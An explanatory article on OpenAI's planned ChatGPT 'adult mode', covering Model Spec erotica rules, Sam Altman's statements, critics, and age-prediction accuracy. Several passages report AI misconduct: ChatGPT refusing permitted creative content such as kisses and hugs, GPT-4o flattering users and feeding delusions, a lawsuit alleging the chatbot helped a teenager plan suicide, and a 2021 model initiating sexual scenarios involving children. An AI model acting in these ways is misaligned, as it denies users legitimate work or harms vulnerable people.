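# Sam Altman's plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT and the "Naughty chats" code

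## ChatGPT's rules on sexual content before the plan, 2024 to mid-2025

Adult mode is the common name for a planned ChatGPT feature that would have let adults have sexual or erotic text conversations with the chatbot. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the plan public in October 2025, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*. Altman said in a post on X that "erotica for verified adults" would arrive in December, according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman scrambles to clear up his ChatGPT porn post*. The feature did not launch that month. In February 2026, unreleased text describing an 18+ setting called "Naughty chats" was found in ChatGPT's Android app. A month later, OpenAI put the plan on hold and gave no new date.

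By the time of Altman's post, OpenAI had been publicly discussing the idea of allowing erotica for seventeen months, and its written rules already allowed some sexual content. People disputed how much the rules allowed and whether ChatGPT followed them.

### What decides what ChatGPT will write

The language model underneath ChatGPT learns from a very large body of text, and OpenAI then trains it further to answer some requests and decline others. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or score the model's answers and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. These people need guidance on what counts as a good answer. In May 2024 OpenAI published a first draft of such guidance, the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The company wrote in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) that researchers and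 trainers would use it as guidelines, and that it would also look into whether models could learn from the text directly.

OpenAI also has controls outside the model. It can block particular requests or monitor accounts for unusual activity, regardless of what the model would have written. Its usage policies, a separate document, set out what customers may do with its products. A user who gets a refusal often cannot tell whether it came from the model or from another control.

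OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it sets out the behaviour the company wants without covering how training produces it. The Spec also applies only to the model, which is one part of a product like ChatGPT. OpenAI usually aims to write the Spec zero to three months ahead of what its models do, so some mismatch between the two is by design.

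### From "NSFW" to "grown-up mode"

One of the six rules in the first Model Spec was "Don't respond with NSFW content", meaning content that is "not safe for work". Laptop Mag's *OpenAI open to explore NSFW content in ChatGPT* quoted the rule, which gave erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity as examples. Below the rule, OpenAI commented that it was exploring whether it could "responsibly provide the ability to generate NSFW content in age-appropriate contexts" through both ChatGPT and the API, the service through which outside developers build on OpenAI's models. SFist's *Sure enough OpenAI is considering getting into the porn racket* (2024) pointed out that the usage policies at the time also ruled out tools unsuitable for minors, including "Sexually explicit or suggestive content".

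The comment drew far more attention than the rule. An OpenAI spokesperson told Quartz that the company had "no intention to create AI-generated pornography". Joanne Jang, who helped write the Spec, was less categorical in an NPR interview published in Michigan Public's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI exploring how to 'responsibly' make AI erotica* (2024). Asked whether users might one day make images that people could call porn, she said, "Depends on your definition of porn". She ruled out deepfakes, meaning fake sexual images of real people. But she thought that perhaps ChatGPT should be able to write a steamy story about two people having sex in a train as a form of creative expression, although the Spec's sample answer to that request was a flat refusal.

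Outside experts in the same report disagreed about whether this was wise. Tiffany Li, a law professor at the University of San Francisco, thought the harm might outweigh the benefit. Renee DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory also saw serious risks, but preferred legal porn from a company with safety in mind to porn from open-source models made without that concern. Most of the argument was about images. Li considered abuse through text, such as a romance scam, less direct and less invasive. Neither expert mentioned the risk of users becoming attached to the chatbot, an objection that came later.

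At Christmas 2024, Altman asked people on X what OpenAI should build or fix in the coming year. When one user asked for looser guardrails, he replied, "Definitely need some sort of 'grown up mode'" (Harshit, 2024). On 30 December he posted a list of common requests from the replies, which included "grown up mode" alongside AI agents, better memory and longer context (Windows Central, *Is ChatGPT getting a "grown up mode" with fewer guardrails?*). He did not commit to delivering any of them, and he did not define "grown up mode", which could have covered violence and swearing as well as sex.

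OpenAI (2025) rewrote the rule six weeks later, in the version of the Model Spec it published on 12 February. The heading became "Don't respond with erotica or gore", and the ban now had explicit exceptions for "scientific, historical, news, creative or other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate". The ban covered text, audio and images. In a revised comment under the rule, OpenAI noted that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" since the first draft. It said it was exploring how to let people generate erotica and gore in age-appropriate contexts, whereas in May 2024 it had been exploring whether it could. It still drew what it called a hard line against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

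The rewrite was part of a wider loosening of OpenAI's rules. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI presented the new version as a commitment to "intellectual freedom" and said it intended the document to cover every reason its models should have for refusing a request. Users could therefore check refusals against a public text. The announcement also reported that, in early tests, models followed the Spec much better than the company's best system from May 2024, but still had "significant room for growth". The 11 April version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) kept the erotica rule and its sample answers unchanged.

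### Three tiers of content

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version dated 27 October 2025, two weeks after Altman's announcement, shows most clearly where erotica sits among the things ChatGPT should not write. It sorts such content into three tiers. The February version had the same three, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

| Tier | What belongs to it | When the model may produce it |
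|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | "only sexual content involving minors" | Never, including when a user supplies the text and asks for a translation or an edit |
| Restricted | Information hazards, such as steps for making weapons, and sensitive personal data | Only when reworking material that the user has supplied |
| Sensitive | Material "such as erotica or gore" | "under specific circumstances", for example educational, medical or historical ones, or when reworking material that the user has supplied |

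Erotica therefore falls in the most permissive of the three categories. Even so, the rule bans erotica, extreme gore and any portrayal of sexual acts that are against the law or lack consent. It makes exceptions for "scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts" in which such material is suitable.

In that list, "artistic" replaced "creative", the word used in February. OpenAI's release notes give no reason for the change. It might be a copy edit, or "artistic" might be narrower, since a sexual scene improvised with a chatbot can be creative without being what most people would call art.

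The change in the erotica rule's rank matters more. Every instruction in the Spec has a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. Until September 2025 the top level was called "Platform", and OpenAI's messages to the model had the same rank. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the company then split this level into "Root" and "System". Nothing in a conversation can override a Root rule. A System rule binds users and outside developers, but OpenAI can override it with a system message, which is an instruction it adds to the conversation. In the October text, the ban on sexual content involving minors and the rules on weapons information, extremism and hate are Root, while the erotica rule is System.

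OpenAI says it has a System level because rules may need to vary with the product and with characteristics of the user, such as age. In principle, the company could therefore lift the erotica ban for a verified adult without changing the published rule, but a user could not lift it by typing "I'm 34". OpenAI does not link this arrangement to adult mode in the text, though it is what one would expect if the company were leaving room for it.

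OpenAI has revised the Spec at least twice since. On 18 December 2025 it added principles for users under 18, which it explained in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). On 18 August 2026 it clarified how ChatGPT should relate to teenagers and made several changes unrelated to sex. The notes for both revisions list no change to the erotica rule, but they mention minor edits without itemising them, so the wording may differ slightly.

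### A love scene and a sexual chat

Suppose two users want ChatGPT to write sexual text about consenting adults. One is a novelist who has spent an hour working with it on a romance manuscript and asks for the scene in which the two leads finally spend the night together. The other opens a new conversation and asks ChatGPT to play a lover and talk dirty.

Under the February 2025 rule, the novelist could argue that the request was allowed because a novel is a creative context. The second user had almost no basis for such an argument. Sexual conversation for its own sake is not science, history, news or a creative work, so it could qualify only under the vague "other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate", and nothing in the Spec suggested that private arousal was one of them. Adult mode would have made the clearest difference for this second kind of request.

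It is less clear how explicit the novelist's scene could be. The Spec still included the train story as a sample request, and OpenAI now accepted an answer that built up the sexual tension and continued without explicit detail. An explicit continuation counted as a violation, even though a story about two strangers on a train is also creative writing. Perhaps a one-line request does not establish enough creative context and a manuscript would. Or perhaps the exception covers sexual themes in fiction but never graphic description. OpenAI did not specify which reading was correct, and the rule's wording favours the first while the example favours the second.

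The Spec was clearer about cases where the novelist had already written the explicit scene and wanted only the grammar fixed. The model was supposed to translate, paraphrase or correct user-supplied text on request, as long as it added no new sensitive material.

Real requests were harder to classify than this pair. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, several writers said they drafted by role-playing scenes with their characters to find out what worked. The resulting text can look just like the sexual chat. The model has only the conversation as input, and OpenAI conceded in 2026 that this rarely reveals a user's full situation or intent.

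In the thread, which dates from around October 2025, writers complained that ChatGPT refused content the rules allowed. One reported having to replace a kiss with two characters pressing their foreheads together. Another could no longer get characters to hug. A third said that after 4 October ChatGPT would not even summarise saved background notes for a story, calling them explicit when they were not. Paying writers in a second thread, *New content filters are crippling creative writting and narrative role-playing*, said ChatGPT toned down romantic scenes in the same way.

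The first poster was half right about the policy. The post quotes it as saying that the assistant "may generate explicit sexual content" in a creative context and attributes this to the usage policies, but the actual sentence was in the Model Spec and was a ban with exceptions. The Spec gave much weaker support for graphic scenes than the poster believed. The writers had a strong case for a kiss or a hug, since neither is erotica and even the train story could be steamy. However, the February and April versions listed two acceptable answers to the train request, and one was "Sorry, I can't help with that," so a model that refused every such story would have been within the rules. OpenAI removed the flat refusal only in the October text, which left one acceptable answer, declining the explicit part and writing the rest.

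Forum posts like these cannot show how common the refusals were, because unhappy users are more likely to post and few included their prompts. Futurism's *Delayed Climax* also reported that the model had lagged behind the relaxed rules, but quoted the first of these threads as its evidence. Still, the timing suggests that OpenAI's safety changes may have played a part. On 3 October the company began rolling out an update to GPT-5 Instant, one of the models behind ChatGPT, to make it better at recognising users in distress. It was already sending sensitive parts of conversations to particular models. OpenAI's notes on the update do not mention romance or sex. Some posters blamed *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, for making the company more cautious generally.

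The reasons OpenAI lists for models departing from the Spec are consistent with either account. Training can lag behind a revised rule or accidentally contradict it, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may also apply what it learned more broadly than intended. For instance, caution learned for conversations about self-harm might affect how it handles a tearful love scene. OpenAI did not say which of these, if any, happened in October 2025.

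The first poster proposed an opt-in switch. Adults who wanted mature content would prove their age, with a government identity number if necessary, and everyone else would keep the default filters without having to verify anything.

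## Altman's public statements, August to October 2025

On 14 October 2025, Altman announced something close to the opt-in switch that the forum poster wanted. He had been talking publicly about sex and ChatGPT since August, at first mainly about what OpenAI had not built.

### Rivals, a lawsuit and tighter limits

Other companies already offered sexual chat by then. In July 2025, Elon Musk's xAI gave its chatbot Grok an anime-style companion called Ani that flirts with paying subscribers. xAI then added a "spicy" mode for images and video, which critics said produced sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift and others, according to PC Gamer's *'You will definitely see some companies go make Japanese anime sex bots'*. Smaller services such as Replika and Character.AI market their chatbots as companions. *Dating chatbot expert* (O'Brien, 2025) cites research by Zilan Qian, a fellow at Oxford University's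 China Policy Lab, that put the number of active users of chatbots designed for romantic or sexual bonding at about 29 million. That figure excludes Character.AI users and people who use general chatbots such as ChatGPT in the same way.

OpenAI was worried about how some people related to ChatGPT. In an interview on 8 August, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, Altman said the worst thing OpenAI had done with ChatGPT so far was to let it flatter users too much. Most people found this annoying, but it encouraged delusions in some who had "fragile mental states". When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that month, some users protested that they had lost a friend or a romantic partner. Almost 6,000 people signed a petition to keep the old model, Nolan reported, and OpenAI eventually restored it.

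In late August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, sued OpenAI and Altman. Adam had died by suicide in April after long conversations with ChatGPT. The family alleges that the chatbot coaxed him into taking his own life and helped him plan it. Their complaint, quoted by Roytburg (2025) in *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI’s new plan to allow adults-only erotica*, calls his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". Although the case is about suicide, critics of the erotica plan soon cited it because it too concerns a vulnerable person growing close to a chatbot. Megan Garcia, who brought an earlier lawsuit against Character.AI's maker in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, told the US Senate that its chatbots had drawn him into sexualised conversations. By 1 December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco, according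 to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's limits during this period. Altman later told the economist Tyler Cowen that the company had decided over the summer to "heavily restrict ChatGPT" (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler, 2025). He explained that new problems had come up and that the company particularly wanted to protect teenagers, but he did not mention the lawsuit. The restrictions also applied to adults, and he admitted that they had annoyed most of ChatGPT's users.

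### August: no "sexbot avatar"

Altman's first remark on sexual chatbots came in the 8 August interview with the video journalist Cleo Abram. She asked him to name a decision that had been best for the world but not for winning the AI race. He said OpenAI could do many things that would "really juice growth or revenue" but go against its long-term goal of staying aligned with its users. He was "proud of the company and how little we get distracted by that", though he admitted the company was sometimes tempted. Abram asked for an example.

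"Well, we haven't put a sexbot avatar in ChatGPT yet," Altman said. He replied "Apparently it does" when Abram remarked that one would probably get people to spend time in the app.

Within days, Altman wrote in a post that OpenAI generally planned to "treat adult users like adults", a phrase that became the slogan for the erotica plan. He added that this would sometimes mean "pushing back on users to ensure they are getting what they really want". Kellogg (2025) had reproduced the post in *Bluesky Thread* by 13 August. Altman's October announcement left out the qualification about pushing back.

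Altman was firmer at a dinner with reporters in the middle of the month. He predicted that some companies would make "Japanese anime sex bots" because they thought they had found something that worked, but said of OpenAI, "You will not see us do that." PC Gamer suspected that the remark was a dig at Elon Musk, with whom Altman was feuding. Altman said OpenAI would try to let people use ChatGPT as they wanted, but not so far that people in a fragile state "get exploited accidentally".

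### September: flirting on request

Altman (2025) went further in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, an essay on OpenAI's website dated 16 September. He wrote that the model would not flirt much by default, "but if an adult user asks for it, they should get it". Teenagers would not get it even if they asked. As a harder example, he wrote that ChatGPT should not give instructions for suicide by default, but should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. Internally, OpenAI used the phrase "Treat our adult users like adults" for this approach of extending freedom as far as possible without causing harm.

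Such a policy depends on telling adults from minors. OpenAI was building software to estimate age from how people use ChatGPT, and if a user's age was in doubt, it would "default to the under-18 experience". In some cases or countries, the company might also ask for an ID. Altman conceded that adults would lose some privacy as a result.

Vaishnavi J, a former head of youth policy at Meta, gave the cautious default some praise in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (2025). But the article also asked how accurate the software would have to be, since a mistake could give a 13-year-old the adult version.

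At its developer conference in early October, OpenAI moved closer to allowing erotica. Futurism's *A Company of Integrity* (2025) reported that OpenAI promised in its guidelines for outside developers to support "mature (18+) experiences" once age verification and other controls were in place. Neither the essay nor the guidelines included a date for this.

### October: "erotica for verified adults"

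On 14 October, Altman posted a statement on X, which Global Nerdy's *OpenAI finally figured out what REALLY we want in an AI chatbot* reproduced in full. Most of it concerned ChatGPT's restrictions and personality rather than erotica. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no mental health problems. He said the company had since "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools, so it could relax the restrictions in most cases. Within weeks, he said, a new version would offer more of the personality that people had liked in GPT-4o. It could "act like a friend", but only if the user wanted that, "not because we are usage-maxxing".

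In the last sentence, Altman said that OpenAI would "allow even more, like erotica for verified adults" in December, as it rolled out age-gating more fully.

Some of Altman's followers objected at once. MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves Into Erotica, Behind Age-Gated ChatGPT* reported that one asked why age gates always had to lead to erotica, when being treated like an adult did not have to mean "perv-mode". Altman answered this kind of complaint by saying that users "won't get it unless you ask for it", according to PinkNews' *ChatGPT erotica is coming, announces OpenAI boss* (2025). In another reply, also reported by MediaPost, he defended the earlier caution by saying that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people." MediaPost gave no source for the 0.1%, and he may have meant it only as an illustration.

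On 15 October Altman posted a longer clarification. In the post, which The Daily Beast quoted, he wrote that he had not expected the mention of erotica to attract so much attention. He said erotica was just one example of more freedom for adults. He also said OpenAI would still forbid things that harm others and would treat users in a mental health crisis very differently from everyone else. "But we are not the elected moral police of the world," he added, comparing the plan to the way society sets boundaries for R-rated films.

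He also said that OpenAI's mental health policies would not change, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash* (2025). This is hard to reconcile with his post the day before, which relaxed restrictions that existed because of mental health. He probably meant that OpenAI would keep the rules for people in crisis and drop the precautions for everyone else. If so, the plan depended on ChatGPT recognising who was in crisis.

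On 17 October, Altman spoke to Tyler Cowen at the Progress Conference and qualified his principle about adults to "treat adults of sound mind like adults". He said of his erotica announcement that he had "kind of dashed this tweet off" and closed his computer, expecting it to be a non-issue. "Boy, did I get that one wrong," he said. He also suggested that people might believe in free expression less than they say they do.

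### What Altman had committed OpenAI to

Taken together, the statements contain four commitments (items 1, 2, 3 and 5) and leave two things open (items 4 and 6).

1. Adults only. Both the September essay and the October posts exclude users under 18.
2. Verified. Altman did not say what counts as verification. OpenAI told Nolan that it would treat users as under 18 if it could not confirm their age with confidence, and that adults would have ways to prove theirs. It is unclear whether an adult whom the software had already classed as one would need to prove anything.
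3. On request. Users would not get erotica unless they asked. This could mean a setting that people turn on, or simply that ChatGPT would wait for the user to bring up sex.
4. Text or other media unstated. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Would Like Us All to Be Grown-Ups* asked OpenAI whether it meant chats only or images too, and had no answer when it published.
5. December 2025. OpenAI later moved the date to the first quarter of 2026, as reported in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026* (2025).
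6. "Erotica" undefined. The word could cover a love scene in a novel, a sexual role-play with the chatbot, or both.

### Whether August and October conflict

Several outlets contrasted the October announcement with the August interview. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, wrote that the plan "stands in contrast" to the earlier remarks, and Futurism called it a remarkable change of tune.

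Taken literally, Altman's August and October statements don't contradict each other. In August he ruled out anime sex bots, meaning sexual characters that a company designs and puts in front of its users. In October he promised that adults could get erotica if they asked for it, which a company can allow without building such characters. He had also used the line about treating adults like adults in August, so he did not invent the principle to justify the plan. His remark to Abram was not a promise, since it ended with "yet".

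Altman's reasons for avoiding sexual avatars are harder to reconcile with his plan to allow erotica. In August he said such avatars would raise usage or revenue at the expense of users' long-term interests and might exploit fragile people. A short erotic story that someone reads once hardly raises either concern. But nightly sexual role-play with a chatbot that remembers the user and acts like a friend could raise both, even without an avatar. Altman announced ChatGPT's friendlier personality and the erotica in the same post.

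If OpenAI really had mitigated the serious mental health issues, there was much less reason by October to worry about fragile people. The worry about chasing growth remained, and Altman responded to it only by denying that the company was "usage-maxxing". So whether the plan went against the spirit of his August remarks depends largely on what he meant by "erotica".

### The case for the plan

Altman argued mainly from adult autonomy. The summer's restrictions applied to everyone in order to protect a small minority, and he told Cowen that more than 99% of adults were fine with the kind of role-play that had caused trouble. Adults can legally read and write sexual fiction in the United States, and it is hard to explain why a general writing tool should refuse to help a 40-year-old with it. The argument is weakest in its condition that the adults be of sound mind, which an age check cannot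 establish. OpenAI needed its "new tools" to assess that, and Altman's post did not describe them.

Fiction writers had a more specific complaint on OpenAI's forum, that ChatGPT refused to write hugs and kisses, and the Cowen interview partly explains it. Altman said that ChatGPT could encourage a user's delusions when role-playing or pretending to write a book. OpenAI responded with changes that he admitted were "in conflict with the freedom of expression policy", and it would now allow some of this again in creative writing and role-play. He did not mention romance, so the interview does not prove that these changes caused the refusals. It does confirm that OpenAI deliberately tightened creative uses for reasons unrelated to sex.

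The comparison with film ratings supports having an age gate, but not much more. A ratings board watches a finished film, which is the same for every audience. ChatGPT writes each reply for a particular user, so nobody can classify the conversation in advance. An R rating is also less strict than what Altman promised, since American cinemas admit children to R-rated films with a parent or guardian.

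### The first objections

The investor Mark Cuban replied to Altman on X, "This is going to backfire. Hard." He argued that no parent would trust OpenAI's age gate to keep children out, and that parents would move their children to other chatbots. Roytburg also quoted him as saying, "This is not about porn". He worried about children forming relationships with a chatbot without their parents' knowledge.

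OpenAI's answer was the cautious default described in item 2. That helps when the software cannot determine a teenager's age, but not when it misclassifies a teenager as an adult with high confidence. It also doesn't settle whether parents would trust it, which was Cuban's commercial point. He was also not sure that the feature would be safe for young adults, a problem that no age gate can fix. "We just don't know yet how addictive LLMs can be," he wrote.

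Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, objected to the timing of Altman's post. It came less than 24 hours after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill to restrict children's access to companion chatbots, according to her office's *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025). The tech industry had lobbied heavily against the bill. She accused AI companies of choosing "'usage-maxxing' over safety", using a word Altman had used to deny that OpenAI was doing this. OpenAI might have waited for the veto to announce the plan, but the veto did not prompt it, since the developer guidelines had already promised adult content.

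Others disagreed about whether erotica was the main problem. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, opposed erotic role-play with chatbots for adults as well as children. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, thought people were conflating erotica with AI romantic relationships. The relationships worried her more, mostly because they could leave users "pretty vulnerable to the AI company", as quoted in 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality*. In her view, the friendlier personality due within weeks deserved more scrutiny than the erotica due in December.

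In late October 2025, Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, wrote a *New York Times* essay headlined "I Led Product Safety at OpenAI. Don't Trust Its Claims About 'Erotica'", which DT Next's *Moral hazard* reprinted. In it, he described how his team found in spring 2021 that a customer's text-based role-playing game, built on OpenAI's models, kept turning into sexual fantasy. One analysis classed more than 30% of players' conversations as "explicitly lewd". Some involved children or violent abductions, and sometimes the AI had initiated these scenarios. OpenAI banned erotic uses after months of debate. "Erotica itself wasn't the problem," Adler wrote. He said the company was concerned about how intensely users became attached to chatbots and lacked the tools to manage that safely.

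Adler therefore wanted proof that the tools now existed. Altman had offered little evidence that the risks were gone. OpenAI did publish figures that week on signs of suicidal thinking and psychosis among its users, but it gave no earlier figures for comparison, so nobody outside the company could tell whether things had improved. Adler proposed regular public reports, perhaps every quarter. This is a modest demand, because saying that risks have been "mitigated" means they have decreased, and OpenAI could have supported that claim by publishing the same measurement from before and after.

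Many critics suspected that the real motive was money. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was losing more than it earned and that Altman had said at the August dinner that it would spend "trillions of dollars" on data centres. Analysts at Deutsche Bank found that European demand for OpenAI's subscriptions had flattened. Qian told O'Brien that erotic content would bring the company "quick money". The critics' best evidence came from Altman, who had given a sexbot as his example of something that would increase growth or revenue.

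The experience of Civitai, a platform for AI-generated art, suggests that erotica might not have made OpenAI money quickly. Civitai allowed adult content from the start, and then had to deal with sexual images of children and fake pornography of celebrities. Under pressure from credit card processors, among others, it blocked deepfakes of real people in 2025, and engagement fell. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Nolan that OpenAI might be trying to keep users who wanted emotional engagement while testing whether it could win others from services like Replika. Altman's posts did not say whether adults would have to pay for erotica.

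## How ChatGPT separates adults from minors

Altman had promised erotica to "verified adults", but in October 2025 OpenAI relied mostly on the age users gave. ChatGPT applied stricter content rules to users who gave an age under 18 at sign-up, so a 15-year-old who entered an adult's birth year got the same chatbot as an adult. That November, testers from the Family Online Safety Institute concluded that ChatGPT's account protections were "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent in blocking harmful content", according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts*.

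OpenAI was already building a stricter age gate, which decides whether a user gets the adult or the teen rules. It combines age prediction with age verification. Age prediction software estimates from account data and behaviour whether a user is under 18. Age verification requires the user to give evidence of age, in this case a live selfie or a government ID.

### Why erotica needed an age gate

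While ChatGPT refused to write erotica for anyone, a teenager whom OpenAI mistook for an adult got the same refusal as everyone else, so the mistake did limited harm. Lifting the ban for adults would also lift it for every minor OpenAI took for an adult, which would make such mistakes more serious even if they became no more frequent.

OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), published on the same day as Altman's September essay, committed the company to blocking graphic sexual content for users it identified as under 18. OpenAI conceded that "even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age". Until age prediction was ready, it considered parental controls the most reliable option for families. These controls help only if a parent knows about the account and the teenager agrees to link it.

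Fortune (2025) reported that Jenny Kim, a partner at the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, questioned how OpenAI would keep children away from adult material and accused the company of "using people like guinea pigs".

### The first delay

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI delayed adult mode from that month to the first quarter of 2026. Fidji Simo, then its head of applications, said the company was still working on how to identify teenagers without misidentifying adults, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). OpenAI had started testing age-prediction software in some countries, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT's adult mode is coming* reported that adult mode would not launch until the software proved effective. Neither article specifies what error rate would have counted as effective.

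GPT-5.2 Instant was already generally refusing fewer requests for sexual text in internal tests, according to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on the GPT-5.2 models released that day. OpenAI treated this as a problem to mitigate, so it was probably not an early version of adult mode. The company found that its existing protections still worked for users it knew to be minors, and it added safeguards in ChatGPT, outside the model, for everyone else.

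"Everyone else" included both adults and teenagers who had lied about their age. OpenAI could not yet tell them apart, so it restricted both.

### From sign-up to teen rules

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026. The European Union was to follow "in the coming weeks", but in May OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026) still described the system as coming there "soon".

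ChatGPT first uses the age a user gives at sign-up. Users who say they are between 13 and 17 get the teen rules immediately. If a user gives an adult age, the software looks for signs that it may be wrong. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the original signals as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is typically active, and usage patterns over time. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, updated in autumn 2026, also mentions the general topics a user talks about.

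Topics probably reveal more about a user's age than the other signals do. A night-shift nurse with a new account might use ChatGPT at the same hours as a teenager with a new account, but the nurse is more likely to ask about a mortgage than about algebra homework. However, a parent may ask about algebra for a child, and a family may share an account. Built In's *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?* pointed out that judging a user likely to be an adult is not the same as knowing it. OpenAI does not disclose how much weight it gives each signal.

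If the user's age is in doubt, the account is supposed to get the teen rules, as Altman had promised. People who use ChatGPT without logging in also get a more protective default. The software can later revise its estimate that a user is an adult. If it does, OpenAI moves the account to the teen version, emails the user and shows a prompt to verify their age. The user can ignore the prompt and keep using the account under the teen rules.

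Those rules reduce exposure to graphic violence, risky viral challenges, depictions of self-harm and content that promotes extreme dieting or beauty standards. They also cover "sexual, romantic, or violent role play", so a 16-year-old who asks ChatGPT to play a boyfriend on a first date falls under the restriction even if nothing sexual happens.

OpenAI explained its reasoning for the rules in the under-18 principles it added to the Model Spec a week after the delay. The principles apply to users aged 13 to 17 and commit OpenAI to putting teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encouraging offline relationships and support, treating teenagers neither as children nor as adults, and being open about what they can expect. The model is supposed to take extra care with romantic or sexualised role-play, explicit content, self-harm, drugs, eating disorders and requests to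 keep unsafe behaviour secret. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the principles.

The first commitment, which puts teenagers' safety ahead of their freedom, explains why OpenAI would restrict an account when the software can't tell whether the user is a teenager, even if that wrongly restricts some adults. But the principles have no effect when the software mistakes a teenager for an adult. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened the rules with ChatGPT for Teens, which bars romantic language altogether (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

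### Appealing to Persona

Adults whom ChatGPT places under the teen rules can appeal through Persona, an outside company that verifies ages for ChatGPT. They start by selecting "Verify age" in the account settings. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. If they submit an ID, Persona checks the date of birth and whether the selfie matches the photo. People who cannot take a selfie can use an ID instead, and they may cover the ID number before uploading it.

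OpenAI says Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days of the check. OpenAI never receives the images. It receives and stores either the user's date of birth or an estimate of their age. In early 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described the result as a yes or no, which would reveal less than a date of birth.

Once Persona has confirmed that a user is an adult, OpenAI lifts the teen rules and stops running age prediction on the account. This prevents adults who use ChatGPT as a teenager might from being misclassified again. But if a 17-year-old who looks older passes the selfie check, age prediction can no longer catch the mistake. An expert quoted by Malwarebytes said that a teenager who "confirms as an adult moves out of teen mode entirely".

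The appeal process mainly serves people whom the software has flagged as possible minors. According to the help page, "Verify age" does not appear in the settings of accounts identified as 18 or older. The software has estimated that these users are adults, but they have not had their age checked and generally can't ask for a check. If "verified adults" meant people who had shown their face or an ID, most adults on ChatGPT were not verified, and OpenAI would have had to let them verify their age before launching adult mode on those terms.

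If ChatGPT moves an account to the adult version because it believes the user has turned 18, a user who is still a minor can select "I'm under 18" and go through the same check. Parents cannot do this for them. Teenagers who gain access this way have little reason to report the mistake, so OpenAI probably hears much more from wrongly flagged adults, who have a reason to appeal when they lose access to something. A low number of complaints from minors would therefore not show that the age gate works.

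### How often the gate is wrong

OpenAI's explanations of age prediction give no error rate. The current help page says only that age prediction "is not perfect". The known figures come from reports by two newspapers in March 2026.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported that the system had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* repeated the figure as the rate "at one point", and The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* as the rate "at times". The figure could therefore describe an early version of the software and may not be the rate today.

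The *Financial Times* gave an error rate of over 10%, according to Business Today (2026), but it is less clear what this figure measures. The Next Web (2026) attributed it to internal testing and took it to mean that roughly one in ten users of any age could be misclassified. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) mentioned it in connection with minors reaching erotica, which would make it much the same as the *Journal*'s number. The two newspapers may have been reporting the same measurement.

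OpenAI did not deny either figure in the replies these outlets reported. It told the *Financial Times* that its "age prediction system performs in line with industry standards", as quoted by Futurism, and that it was still improving accuracy. It gave the *Journal* a similar answer and added that no such system would ever be foolproof. These replies don't answer the objection, even if true. Other companies mostly use age estimates to decide which videos or accounts a teenager sees, and an error rate normal for that purpose could still be too high for sexual chat. OpenAI also didn't name a standard in these replies that outsiders could compare with the 12%.

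The best independent evidence is more recent but does not give an error rate. For *ChatGPT for Teens*, a risk assessment by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, testers used accounts registered to adults and repeatedly told ChatGPT that they were 13. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even after about 1,000 prompts over a week that suggested a teenage user, according to *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026). The testers were adults posing as children on a handful of accounts, so the sample is not representative, and the software may need more than a week to identify a teenager. Still, the cautious default did not take effect even when users gave a very clear reason to doubt that they were adults.

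### What the error rates mean in numbers

About 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT every week, according to the *Journal*. If the age check mistakes 12% of them for adults, it misclassifies about 12 million minors, and even a 1% error rate would misclassify about 1 million.

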